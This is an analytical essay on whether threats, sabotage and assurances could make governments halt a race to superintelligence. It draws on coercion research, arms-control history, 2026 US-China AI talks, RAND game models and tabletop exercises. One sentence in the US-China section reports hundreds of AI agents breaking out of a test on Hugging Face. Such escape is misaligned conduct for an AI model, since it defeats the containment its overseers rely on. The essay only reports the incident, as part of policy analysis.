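The best evidence on compellence is the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which the political scientist Todd Sechser published in 2011. He and Matthew Fuhrmann used its 210 cases to compare nuclear and non-nuclear states. Sechser left out threats made only to deter a state from acting.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that about 30% of the threats they studied succeeded, meaning that the target met all the demands without the challenger having to fight a significant battle. The figure rises to about 40% if compliance after serious fighting also counts. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin found a similar success rate, 32%, in a much smaller set of American attempts after the Cold War.

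These rates are hard to apply to a new case because governments choose when to make threats. James Fearon points out that crises are not a random sample of disputes. Targets that give way early are missing from the data, as they are from counts of sanctions, so threats look less effective than they are. But challengers may not make demands they expect the target to refuse, which would make threats look more effective. The same problem makes it difficult to prove that compellence is harder than deterrence, since nobody can count all the actions that deterrent threats prevented.

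Sechser also tried to explain why strong states so often fail to coerce weak ones. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010) he argued that a target worries about its reputation, because a powerful neighbour that wins one concession may come back with a larger demand. A challenger could offset this by asking for less or by offering something in return, but very powerful challengers tend to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation. A small country facing an American demand to close its AI laboratory might reason the same way, and so might China.

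An ultimatum also warns the rival, which makes a later attack on the project less likely to succeed. Suppose a surprise act of sabotage would stop a project 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time after the rival has had a week to copy its files and guard its buildings. If the threatener would attack after a refusal, an ultimatum would be the better way to stop the project only if the rival were at least 43% likely to obey it. Going by Sechser's data, the chance is probably lower than that. But an attack might start a war, and a threatener that badly wanted to avoid one could reasonably issue an ultimatum even if it had worse odds of stopping the project.

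### What kind of pressure makes a government stop

In *Bombing to Win*, Robert Pape examined more than thirty bombing campaigns in which one state tried to coerce another. He concluded that punishment by attacking civilians almost never made a government give in, because people can endure a great deal and rarely turn against their leaders while being bombed. Campaigns worked through denial, by convincing the government that its military strategy would fail.

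Pape's comparison of two American campaigns against North Vietnam is the most useful for an AI project. From 1965 to 1968 American aircraft bombed the North heavily without changing its policy. The North's allies in the South were then fighting mostly as guerrillas, who needed few outside supplies. In 1972 the North invaded with tanks and artillery, which needed fuel, roads and ammunition. American bombing helped stop the invasion, and Hanoi signed a peace agreement the following January. Pape credits denial, but Washington had also dropped its earlier opposition to Northern troops staying in the South, so the agreement required the North to concede less than it had previously refused to.

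Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) tested Pape's conclusion statistically, using campaigns from 1917 to 1999. It found that success was more likely when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no clear difference. This agrees with Pape, although researchers have to judge how vulnerable an army was, and they usually already know who won.

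A rival that trains its models in a few enormous data centres resembles North Vietnam in 1972, because its plan depends on things an enemy can hit. If it spreads training over many small sites, or gets by with much less compute, it is closer to a guerrilla force, and sabotage can do less to stop it. Pape also warned that denial wins concessions only on the goals the coercer has put out of the rival's reach, and that the coercer has to keep up the pressure until the settlement is in place.

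### Why stopping late costs so much

Money already spent makes a late halt less attractive. In the earlier model, sabotage had to work 90% of the time to deter a dash that cost 5 units and had an expected prize of 50. Once the government has spent four of those units, it can't recover them by stopping, so it compares the prize with only the remaining unit.

| Stage of the project | Cost still to pay | Chance of success without interference | Denial needed | Certain penalty needed |
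|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 5 | 50% | 90% | 45 |
| Most costs spent | 1 | 50% | 98% | 49 |
| Most costs spent, results promising | 1 | 80% | 98.75% | 79 |

The last column gives the size of a penalty that the government is sure to suffer for continuing, whether or not the project succeeds. The step from 90% to 98% is larger than it looks, because the project's chance of surviving sabotage has to fall from one in ten to one in fifty. The penalty hardly changes at first and rises steeply only when the project is going well, which is also when rivals are most alarmed.

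The table leaves out the humiliation of surrender. If the leadership counts giving way in public as a loss of 10, it would rather spend the last unit on a project that is certain to fail. Denial therefore can't compel this government to stop, however good the sabotage is. The threatener has to add a penalty of at least 9 for continuing, or make surrender less embarrassing. It could deliver the demand in private, as Kennedy did with part of his bargain, or slow its own project at the same time so that both governments can call the result an agreement.

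Leaders may also find it harder to give up something they think of as theirs. Psychologists have found that people typically dislike a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain. Superintelligence is a possible gain before a dash to build it begins, but after two years of speeches about national leadership, leaders may see stopping as a loss.

### Whether the rival can trust a promise

Schelling illustrates the need for assurance with the Persians' instructions to their envoys to some Greek cities. The envoys were to promise that cities that abandoned their allies would suffer no harm, and to threaten slavery only if the cities refused. A city that expected to be burned either way would have had no reason to comply.

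Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state's power can make its threats more believable and its promises less so, because a state strong enough to punish a rival for refusing can also punish it after it complies.

Suppose the threatener is certain to impose a penalty of 100 if a nearly finished project continues. According to the table, a penalty of 49 should be enough to make the rival halt. But if the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that it will suffer the same penalty even after halting, then halting reduces its expected penalty by only 40, and it carries on. The threat works only if the rival puts that chance below 51%. Making the penalty for continuing more certain wouldn't help, since the rival already fully believes in it.

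Other governments remember the example of Libya. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with British and American officials, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Inspectors came in, and American aircraft carried nuclear equipment to Tennessee. Washington lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), attributed the success partly to American assurances that the United States wanted Libya to change its policy and was not seeking to overthrow its government.

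In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Libya had been years away from a bomb that might have saved Gaddafi. The accusation is also unfair to the officials who negotiated the bargain, since they did not foresee the uprising. But a government thinking about surrendering a weapons programme cares less about what negotiators intended than about what their successors might do.

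A state that halts an AI dash would also need its rival to promise not to use the time to win the race. Libya gave up weapons that the United States already had, so it fell no further behind by doing so. If China stopped and American laboratories kept going, the gap would grow every month. The United States could offer to stop too, or to share some of the benefits, but China would have to trust a promise that the United States could easily break if it won. Other countries may be more reassured by resilience they build themselves, because it doesn't depend on anyone else keeping a promise.

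### Proving that a project has stopped

After Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, Castro refused to let inspectors into the country. Soviet ships instead carried the missiles home on open decks, where American aircraft could photograph them. A government that halted an AI project would have no comparable way to show that it had stopped, because it could switch off a data centre that satellites can see and carry on elsewhere with a copy of the model.

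MIRI objects that threatening sabotage to win inspections is circular if the threatener needs those inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the red line. The threatener could instead threaten harmless projects or unrelated assets, but MIRI thinks this seems to be unprecedented, and that openness won by such blackmail would need the closest scrutiny before anyone could trust it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable through further training and better surrounding software, so a model that passed inspection in March might be more dangerous by June.

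Iraq in the 1990s is at least a partial precedent. After the Gulf War, the United Nations kept severe sanctions on the whole Iraqi economy to make the government reveal and destroy its weapons programmes. Inspectors destroyed a great deal, but Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for years and obstructed inspectors so often that the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. By 2003 coercion had worked and Iraq had no stockpiles left, but it could not or would not prove this, and the United States did not believe it and invaded. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was.

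Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds a related problem in the 1963 talks over nuclear testing. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would have needed to inspect some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from the science. If there had been 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have had a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance. The governments were arguing about how much uncertainty they could accept and how much spying they would allow. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

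Daley imagines a modest arrangement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. This would give each side warning without making anyone stop. But inspectors learn things useful to a saboteur, and better AI analysis would extract more secrets from the same records. Daley adds that a state expecting a lasting, decisive lead has no reason to join, so the arrangement would leave out the state its rivals would most want to monitor.

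A government under threat of sabotage would be especially reluctant to let in inspectors from the country threatening it. It might accept inspectors from a third country or an international body if they reported only whether the project had stopped. The threatening country would then have to trust their report.

### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. The two governments made the dialogue official when Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the dialogue in its list and says the two sides would meet again in November and set up a channel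 for AI incidents.

Washington named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump claimed Xi seemed to like the term, while Beijing said only that it respected the American wording. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no date for opening the incident channel and did not define an incident or say what information the two sides would share.

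The planned US-China channel for AI incidents might cover attacks like the one in July on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test. A government hit by such an attack could mistake it for a deliberate one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

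On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later the US government tightened its chip controls. On 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

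Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

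| | Offered | Refused, or shown no sign of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Incident channel, exchange of testing methods, joint safeguards, human involvement in major military decisions | Giving up its lead, international regulation, ending chip controls |
| China | Dialogue and incident channel, coordination on safety risks, a larger role for the United Nations | Slowing down its AI industry, accepting the chip controls |

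The evidence that China refuses to slow down comes from advisers rather than the government. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. But Gao also said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to the Free Press Journal. That position is closer to the narrow red line Hendrycks and Khoja want than to a general refusal.

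The next round of the China-US AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. On 3 December the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The next day Beijing accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The new export controls have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but Alibaba says it is training its next model on its own chips.

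Neither government has publicly demanded that the other halt a project, so the dialogue is not an attempt at compellence. It could still help later, because a demand to stop needs a private channel for delivering it and discussing what the rival would get in return. But Trump has made it harder to reassure China about stopping. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said on 20 November that the two countries could build safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese leader who believed the second statement would have little reason to stop first.

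## What game models, crisis exercises and probability estimates show

No government has yet abandoned an attempt to build superintelligence because of a threat, or continued one despite a threat, so researchers have had to study hypothetical cases. Some have built mathematical models of the race to build it, some have asked officials and experts to role-play a crisis, and one has estimated the probability of each step in the MAIM argument.

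### A race between two countries

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a pace of AI development without knowing what the other will choose. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B for adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the extra danger, such as an AI that nobody can control.

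Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 10. Each country can then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, although they would each have got 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

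(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side, 20 here, is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first. If c were 30, accelerating alone would bring only 50, so a country would do better to hold back if its rival held back. But if its rival accelerated, it would still want to accelerate, because it would suffer the extra danger either way. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which both countries might hold back or both might race, depending on what each expects of the other.

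The model assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. If the United States put c at 10 and China put it at 30, the United States would accelerate whatever China did. China would expect this and accelerate as well, so one confident government is enough to start the race.

### Adding threats to the model

Nobody in this model can sabotage a project or punish a country for finishing one. Someone always develops AGI, so sabotage could at most change who gets there first. Still, simple threats are easy to add to the example.

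If the rival is holding back, the country gains 10 by accelerating. Any one of three changes would cancel this gain: chip controls that raised x from 25% to 37.5%, resilience that cut the difference between A and B from 80 to 40, or a penalty of 10 that was certain to be imposed. If the rival is already accelerating, the gain is 20, so the penalty has to be 20 as well. Chip controls and resilience then have to remove the whole advantage of accelerating, because the danger no longer gives the country any reason to hold back. A threat that deters a government that trusts its rival to hold back can therefore fail to deter one that doesn't, even if both fully believe the threat.

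### Punishment in a race that lasts several rounds

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. The countries can adopt a grim trigger strategy, in which each holds back until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This threat to accelerate in response is the only punishment in the study.

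Suppose each round gives each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 4 to a country that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country can expect a total of 87 from holding back and 64 from accelerating first, so the threat works. If the chance is 60%, it can expect 62 from holding back and 64 from accelerating first. The threat stops working when the chance reaches about 52%.

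The threat to race fails because AGI may arrive in the same round as the betrayal, before the other country can respond. A threat to retaliate against a finished superintelligence has the same weakness. But unlike a threat of war, a threat to race is one the threatener would usually want to carry out. A country whose rival has started racing does better to race too, unless being behind brings unusually large benefits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment can work only if countries can detect that a rival has broken its word.

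The interim returns alone can also make accelerating the better choice. Consider a case where c is 30, so both governments think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and each must choose one pace and keep to it. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, holding back is still slightly better, with a payoff of 87 compared with 86 for accelerating. With a 5% chance, accelerating is better, at 126 compared with 117, because the extra profits continue for longer. A threat meant to deter a dash for AGI may therefore have to outweigh years of ordinary profit as well as the value of AGI.

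Abraham and colleagues list many things their model leaves out, including private companies, unequal countries and the possibility that coming second is better. If coming second were better (B larger than A), for example because the second country could learn from the first one's accidents, neither country would want to accelerate.

### A model in which both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage between the United States and China. Its first version is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

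Every prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes in the same order. With invented growth figures, a country might get 5 for sabotaging a rival that cooperates, 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both sabotage, and 1 if it is the only one to cooperate. Under MAIM, the prospect of sabotage is supposed to be enough to deter a rival. In Root's first model the sabotage happens, which makes it closer to brute force than to deterrence. Assurance is also harder, since a country that promised to leave a restrained rival alone would gain by breaking its promise.

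This result depends on how much the saboteur loses by sabotaging. If the victim's retaliation reduced a lone saboteur's payoff in the example from 5 to 3, two cooperating countries would have no reason to stop cooperating. The threat of retaliation would then protect the AI projects, much as Wildeford and Delaney want American threats to do.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, followed by repeated play and then pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, think repeated play can help countries cooperate. The findings may differ because wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes let one side end the contest suddenly, which leaves less time for a reputation for restraint to be useful. A high chance of AGI in each round has the same effect in the RAND study.

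Only Root's last addition makes cooperation more likely. It includes dangers that build up over time and affect both countries, such as terrorists misusing AI or systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. These could lead the two governments to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' single-round model, a high shared cost, c, makes mutual restraint stable. Neither paper finds that a threat of sabotage could produce such cooperation or restraint.

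### The Two Moonshots exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play advisers to an American president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of a crisis, and the group recommends a response. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, describes 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on them, or about 13 people a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has now run hundreds of simulations.

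*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. If these were of average size, about 80 people took part. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

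Participants often responded to news of a Chinese dash by wanting to speed up American AI, which is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. They often wanted to invest more in AI and relax energy rules, and they also discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Beyond that, their advice depended on their beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to cut short its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

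This is reasonable evidence that people who believe in decisive advantage are more willing to threaten a rival. It is weaker evidence that the belief causes the willingness, because the beliefs weren't assigned at random, and people who already favoured confrontation with China may have been more inclined to expect a decisive advantage. The exercise also can't show whether a threat would have stopped China, because all the participants advised the American side. They also had better warning than a real government could count on, since the scenario opened with the cost and deadline of the Chinese project. Even so, they recognised that they would have to judge whether the technical claims behind that deadline were true.

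Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". Six sessions can show which questions officials would struggle with, but not how often a government would choose sabotage.

### Games in which players attack each other's projects

In tabletop games that MIRI described in April 2025, teams playing the United States and China commonly used covert methods to sabotage each other's AI projects. The games were *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might automate its own development. Abecassis reported that sabotage slowed both sides, but that he had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in these games.

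This counts against deterrence by denial, because the sabotage didn't stop the projects and the expectation of more sabotage didn't persuade either side to give up. But the evidence is thin, and Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited. If sabotage halted development in a quarter of games, there would still be a 6% chance of it never happening in ten independent games. In a tabletop game, the rules or the referee also determine how much damage an attack does, so the result partly reflects what the designers believed about sabotage. And players who have come to play a game about superintelligence have little reason to stop building it.

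Players sometimes go further than covert sabotage. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race, usually played by four teams, including governments such as the United States and China. Its developers say that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that this has become a greater concern over time. They also found that technology firms tend to race each other and often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments.

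These attacks make a threat of force somewhat more believable, because they show that people in a losing position will consider carrying it out. But an attack means that deterrence failed or that nobody tried it. A game in which the leader held back for fear of attack would be better evidence that threats work, though that might be hard to tell from ordinary caution. Players are also probably more willing to attack than a real government would be, because they risk no real cities.

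### Delaney's estimate

Delaney reduces the MAIM argument to three claims and gives his confidence in each:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (60%).

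He expects China to become much more aware of AI's implications, but thinks its establishment may still find talk of decisive advantage hard to accept. On the second claim, he thinks the case for attacking is strong but doubts that Chinese leaders would find it easy to start. On the third, he thinks a determined China could do fairly effective damage without using nuclear weapons, and that Washington would very much want to avoid a major war. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more.

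The same figures give a probability for each way the argument could turn out:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by Delaney's figures the chance that attacks cause such a delay is 42%. His 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way. The 17% is the most worrying figure in the table because it covers the cases in which China has done serious damage and neither side has backed down.

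The chain is also a poor measure of deterrence. If Washington decided not to dash because it expected Chinese attacks, China would have no reason to attack, so the second claim would be false and the success would be counted in the 28%. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly, if it expected to lose the confrontation. If such cases accounted for 10 of the 28 points, the chance that threats or attacks would stop an American dash would rise from 25% to 35%.

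### How much the estimate moves

Changing any one of Delaney's figures by 20 points changes the result by several points:

| Claim changed | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 18% | 32% |
| China delays American AI | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down | 17% | 34% |
| All three | 8% | 58% |

Even if it were certain that China would attack effectively once it feared disempowerment, the probability of the whole sequence would be only 42%. But a reader 10 percentage points more confident than Delaney about every claim would get 39%, and one 20 points more confident would get more than double his estimate of 25%. That estimate is a careful summary of one person's judgement, and no one has a record of similar events to check it against.

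Delaney multiplies the figures partly because he considers the claims largely independent. Multiplying doesn't require independence if each figure is the probability given that the earlier claims are true, which is how he words the estimates. The difficulty is making sure the 60% for American retreat is conditional on China having attacked.

Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to respond strongly. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or tough. A cautious government would back down 90% of the time and a tough one 30%, which averages 60%. If China can partly tell them apart, it might mount an effective attack on the cautious one 80% of the time and on the tough one 40%, which also averages 60%. Because most attacks would then target the government more likely to back down, the chance of retreat after an attack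 would be 70%, and the final result would rise from 25% to 29%.

The connection could also work the other way. An attack bad enough to delay the United States by six months might kill people or cut off power to a city, and make retreat politically impossible. If that reduced the chance of retreat to 40%, the result would be 17%.

### What the findings share and what they leave untested

The value of being first is central to the models, the exercises and Delaney's chain. The RAND study represents it as A − B, participants in Two Moonshots disagreed about it, and the first claim in Delaney's chain fails without it. A government that could persuade its rival that AGI would bring no lasting advantage might not need to make threats.

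The models, exercises and estimates also suggest that sabotage can happen without ending the race. Both sides sabotage each other in Root's first model and in the games Abecassis saw, and Delaney estimates a 40% chance that the United States would carry on after an effective attack. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers share many assumptions. Three of the sources come from RAND, and Delaney's estimate follows a review of the MAIM debate that included MIRI's objections.

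None of this work compares how well threats of denial and threats of punishment deter the same dash to build advanced AI. It also does not test whether a government would believe a threat of sabotage it could not verify, or a promise that it would be safe if it stopped.

An exercise could test some of this by randomly assigning a team to receive a threat of sabotage, a threat of sanctions or no threat before it decides whether to dash. If teams dashed in 80% of sessions without a threat and 50% with one, the organisers would need roughly 40 sessions of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. RAND has run enough sessions of other exercises to show that this is feasible. The players would be risking only a two-hour game, so the results would probably be more useful for comparing threats than for predicting how often any of them would work.
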